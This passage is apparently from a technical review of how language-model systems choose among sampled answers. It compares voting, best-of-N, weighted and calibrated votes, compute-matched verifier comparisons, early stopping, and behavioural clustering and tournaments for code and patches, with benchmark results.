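Voting doesn't use the verifier, so the voting score should be the same in every row. It is higher in the Skywork row, which suggests that those runs used different samples for some generators, so the figures in that row can safely be compared only with each other.

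Calibration added 2.0 points to the weighted vote on average across these five verifiers. With the weakest of them it added almost nothing, because no weighting can extract information that the scores don't contain. On MATH-500 the average gain was 0.8 points, or two to three problems out of 300. Best-of-$N$ still won for some pairs. With Mistral-7B as the generator and Qwen-PRM-7B as the verifier, it scored 40.0% on MATH-500, compared with 37.6% for the calibrated vote and 29.3% for voting. This is expected with a weak generator and a good verifier.

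The paper's headline result is that, over all 35 pairs, the calibrated vote matched the ordinary weighted vote with 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. These savings sound more impressive than the gains in accuracy because the weighted vote improves so slowly in large pools that it needs many more samples to match a small gain. Kuang and colleagues calculate that after 127 queries, calibrating on 100 problems has saved as much computation as it used, but this leaves out the effort of getting the known answers.

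The calibrated weights transferred fairly well between subjects. On MMLU-Pro questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary weighted vote scored 57.7%, and a vote calibrated on 50 questions from the same subject scored 58.8%. When the calibration questions came from a different subject, the ordinary vote scored 57.6% and the calibrated vote scored 58.2%, so about half of the small gain remained.

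A learned rule can also use more than votes and scores. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model on five features of each answer, covering how often it appears, how close it is in meaning to the other answers, and how consistent the reasoning behind it is. The model was more accurate than voting at the same budget on three datasets, with the largest gains on question answering.

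### How much resampling helps

Rakhsha and colleagues designed Majority-of-the-Bests for problems where best-of-$N$ is unreliable. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 returned the correct answer between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on which samples it drew. Majority-of-the-Bests returns the most frequent winner across resamples, which prevents unlucky errors when the correct answer wins most often but also removes the chance of a lucky success when a wrong answer wins more often.

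The subsets must be much smaller than the pool. With $m = N$ in a large pool, the top-scoring sample appears in 63% of the subsets and wins all of them, so the rule is the same as best-of-$N$. The researchers prove that the estimated shares approach the true ones if $m$ grows with $N$ but ever more slowly. Setting $m = \sqrt{N}$ worked about as well as the best of seven growth rates. An adaptive version picks a subset size at which shrinking the subsets by a quarter changes the shares little.

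They tested the rule on 30 configurations (five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models) with 128 samples per question. It beat best-of-$N$ in 25 of them. On MATH-500, the averages over the six configurations were:

| Best-of-$N$ | Voting | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56.7% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 63.2% |

Best-of-$N$ was a weak baseline there, as voting already beat it in five of the six configurations. Resampling made its largest gain over best-of-$N$ with Llama-3.1-8B, from 51.6% to 62.9%, but this only matched the weighted vote's accuracy. Its 1.4-point average lead over the weighted vote better measures what resampling adds. The rule also uses only the order of the scores, so it can't collapse as the weighted vote did on CommonsenseQA, an advantage that the averages don't show.

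Montgomery and colleagues found similar gains for other hybrids. On the 2025 AIME, the weighted vote scored 68.8% and pessimistic verification 69.1%, compared with 66.6% for voting and 60.8% for best-of-$N$.

### The guarantee behind Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority has the strongest theoretical support of the four rules. It may submit up to $k$ different answers, and it succeeds if any is correct. This suits a system that can test several answers or show them to a user. Only the results for $k = 1$ apply to a system that must return one answer.

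Let $p$ be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer, $\varepsilon$ the verifier's root-mean-square error over the model's samples, and $\varepsilon^*$ its error on the correct answer. Di and colleagues set the threshold at three quarters of $p$ and prove that, leaving out constants,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \varepsilon^* + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{pk}} + \frac{1}{p}\,e^{-Np/32}$$

The last term approaches zero as the pool grows, and no rule can improve on the other two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Best-of-$N$ lacks this guarantee because its worst-case regret grows with $N$.

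The proof uses the fact that a verifier with a small average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. An answer with probability $\pi$ contributes $\pi$ times the squared error of its score to the average squared error, so its score is off by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\pi}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the score of an answer that makes up a quarter of the samples can be off by at most 0.1, while the score of one that appears once in 400 samples can be off by 1, the whole range of the scale.

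They also prove that a weighted vote can fail no matter how many answers are sampled, even when every score is exact. Suppose 10% of the samples give the correct answer, worth 1, and 30% give a flawed answer worth 0.5. The flawed answer wins with a weighted total of 0.15, against 0.10 for the correct one. The theorem depends on this partial credit. If every wrong answer were worth 0, a weighted vote with exact scores would always choose correctly when at least one sample was correct.

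The guarantee is of limited use in practice because setting the threshold requires $p$, which nobody knows for a new question, and the pool must be large. Even with 2,000 samples and $p = 0.1$, the last term is about 0.02.

In the experiments, Qwen3-4B generated the answers and AceMath-7B scored them. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem, the accuracy depended on the threshold and on $k$:

| Rule | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
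| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$N$ | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Voting | 86.4% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least two votes | 86.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, at least eight votes | 87.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% |

Dropping answers that appeared only once raised best-of-$N$ by 2.4 points at $k = 1$, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that the highest-scoring wrong answers are usually rare. With this filter, best-of-$N$ led majority voting by at most one point, or five problems, and the table reports the best threshold, chosen after the results were known. At $k = 10$ the rules performed almost equally. On the 2024 AIME, best-of-$N$ tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held steady and beat both other rules from 200 samples up.

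### Fitting a hybrid

A developer can fit and test a hybrid on saved, scored pools of the kind described earlier:

1. Split the labelled problems, not the samples, into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Run voting, best-of-$N$ and Majority-of-the-Bests with $m = \sqrt{N}$ on the fitting set. None of them needs fitting, and the gap between voting and best-of-$N$ shows roughly how far to trust the verifier.
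3. Choose one adjustable rule, such as the weighted vote with $b$ or pessimistic verification with $\alpha$, and try a range of values. A wide range of values with similar accuracy is safer than a narrow peak.
4. Count fixes and breaks against voting on the test set, and keep voting if the hybrid has no clear lead.

The fitted weights can be wrong for a new generator even if the verifier stays the same. Kuang and colleagues found a different best value of $b$ for each generator. A stronger generator has a higher $q$, so common answers should get more weight.

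A new verifier may use a different scale. If it scored most solutions between 0.8 and 1, the ordinary weighted vote would be close to a plain majority vote, and a $b$ of 0.5 would no longer count any of those solutions against their answers. A change of scale does not affect Majority-of-the-Bests, but a verifier that ranks solutions worse can. Pool size also matters, because a threshold of 1% requires one vote in a pool of 100 and ten in a pool of 1,000.

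With too few labels, the fitted value is mostly noise, because only problems where the candidate settings return different answers affect the choice. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) warns that weights learned from a very small set are likely to be inaccurate and may do worse than an equal vote among the verifiers. When Kuang and colleagues calibrated DeepSeek-7B with the Skywork verifier on 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three random choices of those problems. The ordinary weighted vote reached 60.3%. With 1,000 calibration problems on MATH, the standard deviation for the same pair was 0.1 points, and the calibrated vote scored 65.5%, compared with 61.5% for the ordinary weighted vote.

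## Mathematics and multiple choice: which rule wins at equal cost

Comparing rules on the same number of samples favours those that use a verifier, because the comparison doesn't count the verifier's own computation. When total computation is equal, a system that only votes can draw more samples instead of running a verifier.

### Counting the cost in votes

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure cost in units of one sampled solution. If a system samples $S$ solutions and writes $V$ critiques of each, and a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total is

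$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

Voting uses no critiques ($V = 0$), so each vote takes one unit. Singhi and colleagues set $\lambda = 2$ for their trained verifier, so each critique takes two units. Eight solutions with 32 critiques each take $8 \times 65 = 520$ units, as much as a vote over 520 solutions. The cross-model panel in *LLMs as a Jury* added only three answers to a pool of 12.

The formula assumes one model both writes and checks the solutions, and it counts only the tokens the model writes. A reward model only reads each solution, which is much faster than writing because it processes all the tokens at once. To compare the two kinds of verifier, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. A model needs about two FLOPs per parameter for each token.

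### A small reward model at almost no extra cost

Montgomery and colleagues used this kind of accounting to test the 1.5-billion-parameter outcome model described earlier. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, to generate 128 solutions to each AIME problem and 64 to each question in GPQA and in LiveBench Math, which is designed to limit leakage into training data. For each problem, they drew 1,000 random pools of 32 solutions and averaged the results.

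| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-$N$ scored 2.9 to 5.8 points lower than voting on all three mathematics sets. Both hybrids, which combine the same verifier scores with vote counts, beat voting on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The verifier was trained only on mathematics, but it helped almost as much on GPQA's science questions as on AIME.

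The published error margins, at most 0.6 points, are too narrow for judging how the rules would do on new problems, because they cover random variation in drawing pools from the saved solutions but not the choice of problems. On AIME 2025, a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Both hybrids came out ahead on all four benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single gap.

Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs on average, and scoring them took $4.1 \times 10^{14}$, or 2% as much. The compute used for scoring would generate about two thirds of one extra solution, so the table is already close to an equal-compute comparison. Scoring takes little compute because the verifier has about a twentieth of the generator's parameters and reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Leaving out the reasoning also made the verifier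 more accurate.

The hybrids helped more with small pools. With four samples on AIME 2024, they reached 79.7%, 3.7 points above voting. Votes among few samples often tie, so more answers depend on the scores.

### When written critiques start to win

Montgomery and colleagues also tested Heimdall, a generative verifier by Shi and Jin that is built on the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. Critiquing 32 solutions, once each, took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, about 76 times as many as scoring them with the small model.

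Heimdall did best with two critiques per solution. With that setting, it began to outperform the low-compute hybrids at a total budget of about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs per problem, enough for about 35 scored solutions or eight to nine solutions with two critiques each. With one critique per solution, it did not match the hybrids at any pool size tested.

Measured in time, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes on a single H100 GPU. Time does not rise in proportion to computation, because a GPU can generate several solutions in parallel. Generating four solutions took 288 seconds, only 15 seconds longer than generating one.

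In the paper's headline result, the low-compute hybrids beat Heimdall by up to 15.3 points on AIME 2025, with the largest lead at a time budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, writing one solution and critiquing it twice takes just under 13.8 minutes, so Heimdall seems to have had only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

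Singhi and colleagues had already shown that the comparison depends heavily on whether it includes the computation used for critiques. On MATH, they used Llama-3.1-8B to write both the solutions and the critiques. With 32 critiques per solution, best-of-$N$ matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions, but generating the solutions and critiques together took eight times as much computation as voting.

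| Model and benchmark | Computation to match voting | Computation for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The first three rows use a verifier trained to write critiques, and the other two use a prompted model without extra training. On GPQA, Llama-3.3-70B needed 256 times the computation for a 2.5% gain.

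These multiples make critiques look worse than they are. On MATH, voting levelled off at about 128 solutions, so extra votes would not have produced the additional accuracy. Critiques are worth considering when extra votes no longer help, particularly on hard problems, where the relative gain on MATH reached 30%. Singhi and colleagues also picked the single solution with the best average critique score. Given how much vote counts helped in Montgomery and colleagues' tests, combining them with critique scores would probably have matched voting with less computation.

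The gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. A gain of 3.8% on the 128 MATH problems is about five problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 64 GPQA questions is one or two questions.

A developer who does use critiques must also decide how to divide compute between solutions and critiques. Singhi and colleagues fitted curves to their Llama-3.1-8B results and found that, for a compute budget $C$, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. Ten times the compute should therefore go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many critiques of each. Training the verifier made a bigger difference than the split. The trained verifier matched the untrained one's accuracy with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute.

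### Where the majority is right and where it is wrong

The verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, whose mixed GSM8K results appeared earlier, is an inverse model. An ordinary reasoning model writes its reasoning $c$ and then an answer $a$. The inverse model learns to produce the reasoning when given the problem $x$ and the answer. To score a sample, it measures how likely the reasoning is given the answer that it led to:

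$$r = \frac{1}{|c|+1}\,\ln q(c \mid x, a)$$

Dividing by the length stops long solutions from scoring badly just because they have more tokens. In early training runs, the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, so Korman, the paper's author, added a penalty that applies unless the reasoning in correct samples is more likely than the reasoning in wrong ones by a set margin.

Korman tested the method with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, drawing 32 samples per problem on GSM8K and Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The table covers only problems with both right and wrong samples.

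| Problems | Number | Inverse model | Voting | Random pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, most samples right | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| Countdown, most samples wrong | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| GSM8K, most samples right | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |
| GSM8K, most samples wrong | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |

Majority voting is nearly perfect when most samples are right and usually fails when most are wrong. Even then, it beat picking a sample at random on Countdown, because the correct answer can get the most votes with less than half the total if the wrong votes are split among different answers.

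On Countdown, the inverse model gained a lot in one group and lost nothing in the other, raising overall accuracy from 75.3% to 96.9%. On GSM8K, it got about 27 more problems right where most samples were wrong and about 23 fewer where most were right. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall scores given earlier were only about a point apart.

The contrast likely arises because a Countdown answer is a whole expression, which shows most of the steps that should have led to it, while many different lines of reasoning could lead to the single number that answers a GSM8K problem.

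The Countdown result also has little practical value for selecting answers, since a few lines of code can evaluate an expression and check it against the target. Every problem in the table has at least one correct sample, so that check would score 100% with almost no compute. Returning the sample with the shortest reasoning scored 86.9%.

### Stopping when the samples agree

Komiyama and colleagues' Bayesian stopping rule, described earlier, saves samples on easy questions. Korman tested a simpler rule on the same problems, which stops sampling once the leading answer is $m$ votes ahead of every other. On GSM8K, this rule reached 74.6% accuracy with an average of about four samples per question, compared with 75.4% using all 32.

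Sampling can stop even earlier with a verifier, because one high score is enough, while a lead of $m$ votes takes at least $m$ samples. With about two samples on average, stopping at the first high score from the inverse model reached 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 69.4% for the vote rule. This comparison doesn't count the compute for scoring the samples, which here requires a pass through a model as large as the generator.

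On multiple-choice questions, a system can also use the probabilities behind each vote. At the end of one solution, a model might give options A to D probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. An ordinary vote records only the letter that the model happens to draw. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, use all four numbers, and decide when to stop with an imaginary series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it that option $k$ is more popular than option $j$. If solution $i$ gives the two options probabilities $\theta_{i,k}$ and $\theta_{i,j}$, the gambler's wealth after $n$ solutions is

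$$W = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \lambda(\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{i,j})\right)$$

If $k$ is not actually more popular than its rival, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With four options, sampling stops when the leader's wealth against each rival exceeds 60. Any of the three other options could win by luck, so the chance of stopping on the wrong leader is at most 3 in 60, or 5%.

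Suppose every solution gives the leader 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2. With $\lambda$ close to 1, the wealth grows by 40% per solution and passes 60 after 13 solutions. If the gambler sees only the letters, the same bet wins 60% of the time and loses 20% of the time, and even with the best $\lambda$ it takes about 39 solutions. Nobody knows the best $\lambda$ in advance, so the actual method averages the wealth over many values, which adds a few solutions. Wealth can at most double with each solution, so this guarantee requires at least six solutions even when they all agree.

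Huang and colleagues tested the method on 90 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test. It needed 46% to 96% fewer solutions than the best-known stopping rules that use only the answer letters. The reduction was largest when they artificially flattened the model's probabilities until the top two options nearly tied. With the original probabilities and a limit of 128 solutions, the method correctly confirmed the leading option in 90.8% of runs for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 89.3% for the better of the other two rules. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose leading option is less clear, the figures were 56.6% and 37.5%.

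The 95% guarantee is only that the returned answer has a 95% chance of being the model's most common one. In the main experiment, about 72% of the returned answers were correct. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of options, so it would not work on open-ended mathematics problems.

### Calling a verifier only on disagreement

A disagreement gate reduces the amount of verification but not the amount of sampling. Agrawal and colleagues ran the checker only when a solver's four samples disagreed, which let them skip it on 74.1% of the GSM8K cases. Checking therefore added 43.6% to the token count, whereas checking every case would have added 168% for the same accuracy.

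On JEEBench, the samples all agreed in only 10.1% of cases, so the gate skipped few checks. Of these unanimous answers, 46.2% were wrong, and the gate passed them unchecked. They made up about 36 of the 772 cases, a small part of the vote's errors on such a hard test. The problem is larger where a model's samples agree more often, as Ding found with gpt-4.1 on GPQA.

Checking unanimous answers helps only a system that can do more than choose among its samples, such as decline to answer, ask a stronger model or write a new solution. Such a system should send at least some unanimous answers to the verifier.

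With yes-or-no verdicts, a gate can be stricter without losing accuracy. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) studies an odd-sized panel of judges in which, as in Shu's experiments, a verifier's verdict replaces one vote. The verdict therefore matters only when the panel splits by a single vote. Calling the verifier only in those cases meant using it on 16.2% of queries, and accuracy was 84.3%, the same as when calling it every time. But the verifier alone was right 87.6% of the time, so the gate makes sense only if there is another reason to keep the panel and each verifier call is expensive.

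In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) withhold the winning answer when its share of the total weight falls below a minimum. They use labelled problems to set that minimum so that the expected rate of wrong answers given to users stays below a chosen limit. On GSM8K, majority voting scored 82.3% and the weighted vote 87.4%. Withholding answers to fewer than 5% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%, so most of the improvement over majority voting came from the weights. A wrong answer that every sample gives still reaches the user, because its share is 100% however low its scores are.

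### Newer models and nearly solved benchmarks

With current systems, many of these comparisons would leave little room for a better selection rule to help. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that plain voting with gpt-oss-20b already reaches 96.7% on AIME. On a 30-problem set, that is one error, so no selection rule could gain more than one problem.

Newer competitions still leave room for improvement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sampled 80 solutions to each of 186 problems from five competitions held in 2025 and 2026, including AIME 2026. Qwen3.6-35B then scored every solution without seeing the reference answer, and best-of-80 selected the solution with the highest score.

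| Generator | Coverage | Best-of-80 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 points |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 points |

The gaps amount to 15 to 30 problems, enough to compare selectors properly. They don't show which selector is best at equal computation, because Hariri and colleagues counted the solutions but not the computation spent scoring them.

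Voting over many samples can add little accuracy even where there is room to improve. On 120 problems from 2024 and 2025 competitions, a single solution by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was right 75.6% of the time and a vote over 80 solutions was right 78.3% of the time, while coverage was 91.7%. The vote compared answers as literal text, so recognizing equivalent answers written differently might have raised its accuracy.

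The model's own confidence can be used to score solutions without extra computation, but it is unreliable. Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability per token lowered accuracy on those 120 problems to 65.8%, well below that of a single sample. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different confidence measure. Choosing the solution whose final part showed the least uncertainty roughly matched voting across seven benchmarks, with a lower average but a higher median.

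On multiple-choice questions, coverage in a large pool is a misleading upper limit on accuracy. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples for each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with up to ten options per question. With gpt-oss-20b at high effort, a single sample was right 45.0% of the time and coverage was 81.9%. Random guessing among ten options would almost always find the correct one at least once in 80 attempts, so much of that coverage could be luck. The 650 questions that the model never got right are more informative, because its samples must have consistently favored wrong options.

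The same method of counting computation works for newer models, but the point at which one rule overtakes another changes, because it depends on the lengths of solutions and critiques, the sizes of the models and the quality of the verifier. In Singhi and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B needed 16 times the computation to beat voting, while the older Llama-3.1-8B needed 128 times on MATH, which suggests that critiques need less extra computation to beat voting as models improve. The small reward model's two-point advantage is less certain to last, because Montgomery and colleagues found it with four sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models, and stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

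## Computer programs: agreement by behaviour, tests and tournaments

Correct programs rarely match as text, so a vote on programs has to compare what they do. Behavioural clustering groups programs that give identical outputs on the same inputs, then returns one from the largest group. It needs a set of inputs but not the correct outputs.

### Counting behaviour instead of text

Suppose a model has written four programs that should each return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty.

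| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [−4, −2] | Empty list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P: sorts the list and takes the last number, or 0 if there is none | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Q: calls the built-in maximum function after checking for an empty list | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| R: starts from 0 and replaces it with any larger number | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S: calls the built-in maximum function with no check | 3 | −2 | crash |

P and Q match on all three inputs, so they form the largest group, and both are correct. Without the empty list, S would join them. Some rules return the shortest program in the winning group, which would then be S, and S crashes on empty lists. With only the first input, all four programs would look the same. But even with good inputs, the vote still fails if most programs share a bug. If three of the four had started from 0, the second input would separate them from the correct one, but the vote would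 still return one of the three.

Ignoring superficial differences between programs can improve a text vote. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) tested a text vote that renamed variables, removed documentation and compared the programs' structure. On HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval's 164 short tasks, this vote scored 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% with three Gemini models. The best behavioural rule scored 98.8%, 96.3% and 92.7%. The text vote never beat simply taking the first program that was valid Python, which scored 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%.

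### Better inputs or a better counting rule

Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of counting behaviour in 18 configurations, covering every combination of three Gemini models, three levels of reasoning effort and two sets of short Python tasks. They drew 50 programs per task and ran each one on 50 inputs. A model listed ten categories of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote five examples of each.

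Their own rule, SemanticVote, works like the vote in the example. It treats a crash as another kind of output but prefers groups of programs that never crash. A weighted version makes each program's vote proportional to how often it runs without error. MBR-Exec, the 2022 method mentioned at the start, gives each program one point on each input for every other program that produces the same output. In the example, P and Q would score 7 points each, and R and S 5 each.

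The choice among these three rules made no significant difference in any configuration. SemanticVote's score ranged from 0.79 points below the weighted vote's to 0.61 points above it. The source of the inputs mattered more. The table shows SemanticVote's accuracy on HumanEval+ with 100 programs per task.

| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
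| Model lists categories, then writes examples | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Random values | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the task description | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

For any one model and source of inputs, the three rules were within 1.4 points of each other. Listing categories first gained only one or two tasks per model over writing inputs directly, which could be chance. The gap between model-written inputs and the examples in the task description is more convincing, at 13 tasks for Gemini 3 Flash. A few good inputs give most of the benefit. In a separate test with that model, accuracy was 95.1% with five inputs, 96.3% with ten and 97.0% with 30 or 50.

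The paper's largest reported gain, 19 to 52 points over majority voting, is weak evidence of how useful behavioural clustering is, because the majority vote in that comparison discards any program that crashes on one or more generated inputs. If a model had added a list containing a word to the inputs in the example above, all four programs would have crashed and the majority vote would have discarded them all. SemanticVote would have recorded the same error for all four and left the groups unchanged.

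The paper also reports a baseline called best-of-$N$, which returns the first valid program in the pool without using a verifier, so it is close to a random pick. SemanticVote scored between 1.9 points below and 1.8 points above this baseline, with an average lead of 0.1 points. On HumanEval+ the baseline came from a separate set of samples, so some of those differences are noise.

These tasks left little room for any rule to improve results. The largest group typically held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, and SemanticVote missed an available correct program on only 2–3% of tasks. It made 119 such mistakes across the 18 configurations, and in 88 of them the model's single answer at zero temperature was correct. The finding that the counting rule hardly matters may therefore not hold on harder problems.

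### GenCluster at the informatics olympiad

Correct programs are much rarer on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. The 2025 contest had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into 39 subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best submission counts for each subtask. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe GenCluster, an NVIDIA system that chooses what to submit. It works in four steps:

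1. The open model gpt-oss-120b writes 5,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers approve it, until it has 100 inputs. It then runs every candidate program on them and groups those with identical outputs.
3. Each group enters a tournament, represented by the program with the longest reasoning behind it. A language model compares that program with the representatives of randomly chosen groups in ten matches, and the system ranks the groups by wins.
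4. The system submits one program at a time from the top-ranked groups, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. Once it gets full marks on a subtask, it moves on to the next.

| Method, choosing from 5,000 programs per subtask | Score out of 600 |
| --- | --- |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random choice | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs are most common | 314.22 |
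| GenCluster, random representatives | 406.49 |
| GenCluster, ranked by average judge score | 441.11 |
| GenCluster, ranked by wins | 446.75 |

The top score would have placed 26th and earned a gold medal, ten points ahead of the best silver medallist's 436.72. GenCluster ran only once with 5,000 programs, so that margin doesn't show that it would reliably win gold. Its lead of more than 130 points over both kinds of majority ranking is much less likely to be luck.

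Ranking groups by size was no better than choosing at random because the most common behaviour on a hard problem is often a shared mistake. If only ten of 5,000 programs are correct, their group ranks below every group of more than ten programs that share a mistake. In the tournament, one program represents each group, so a group of 1,000 starts with no advantage over a group of ten. On the short Python tasks, by contrast, a large majority of programs usually behaved correctly.

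GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. But the gap to the unconstrained score, which counts the best program in the pool regardless of the submission limit, also widened. A larger pool contains more groups to rank, while the limit stays at 50 submissions per problem, or about eight per subtask. Suppose the correct group wins eight of its ten matches and each wrong group has an even chance in every match. About 5.5% of wrong groups will then win at least eight by luck. That is five or six groups out of 100, but 55 out of 1,000, far more than the system can submit.

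Samadi and colleagues found that the best program was in one of the top 50 groups for 35 of the 39 subtasks. This figure overstates the ranking's quality, because the subtasks of a problem share its 50 submissions. Adding test inputs made the groups purer but also created more of them. Playing more than ten matches per group brought little further improvement.

Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. With the same total number of tokens, the simpler methods could have chosen from 10,000 programs. They would probably still have lost, since a bigger pool does not correct a vote that favours common mistakes. The results also depend on the contest's rules, which give GenCluster several tries at each subtask and report the score after each one. It would not score 446.75 by returning a single program.

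### Popular mistakes in pools from several models

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) warn of a "popularity trap", in which models agree on plausible but wrong code. For each problem, they collected ten programs from each of ten small open models and selected ten of the 100 for testing. They counted the problem as solved if at least one of those ten passed.

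They measured agreement with a metric called CodeBLEU, which compares programs' text and structure, not their behaviour. One strategy took the ten programs most similar to the rest of the pool. Another built a varied set by repeatedly adding the program least like those already chosen. The simplest took the first program from each model.

| Problems solved | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
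| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of problems | 164 | 525 | 454 |
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Ten most similar programs | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| First program from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Varied set of ten | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| At least one of the 100 passes | 141 | 205 | 185 |

On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, the similar set solved 25 problems and the varied set 164. Much of that gap would exist even if popular programs were no more likely to be wrong than others. Ten near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so they give little more than one attempt, while ten different programs give up to ten attempts. The study is good evidence for testing varied candidates when a system can test several. It doesn't show how often a behavioural vote would fail when the system must return one program. On LiveCodeBench, even the varied set did worse than taking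 one program from each model.

### Voting on patches

Many coding systems now work on existing software, where the answer is a patch (a set of changes to files in a repository). The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the system can't see.

Behavioural clustering is harder here because there may be no simple function to call with a list of inputs, so some systems vote on the text of the patches. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes one such system, Agentless, which removes formatting differences, groups the patches that then match, and submits one from the largest group. Another system, TRAE, has a model review the patches before the vote.

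Patches can also agree in part. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, measured the overlap between the sets of lines $L_i$ and $L_j$ that two patches change:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|L_i \cap L_j|}{|L_i \cup L_j|}$$

If one patch changes four lines, another changes five and they share three, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. Choosing the patch with the highest average overlap among four attempts resolved 48.0% of issues, compared with 44.9% for a random choice, averaged over six settings of the gpt-oss models. This method requires no judge and no test runs, but patches tied for first place on 17% to 47% of tasks, depending on the setting. The researchers' own method, which compares which of the model's internal sub-networks were active while processing each patch, broke such ties but resolved only 48.2% of issues.

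### Running tests and reading code

A verifier for patches can run tests or read the code. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *R2E-Gym*, using the same 26 attempts per issue by an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter model. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of issues, and coverage was 64.4%.

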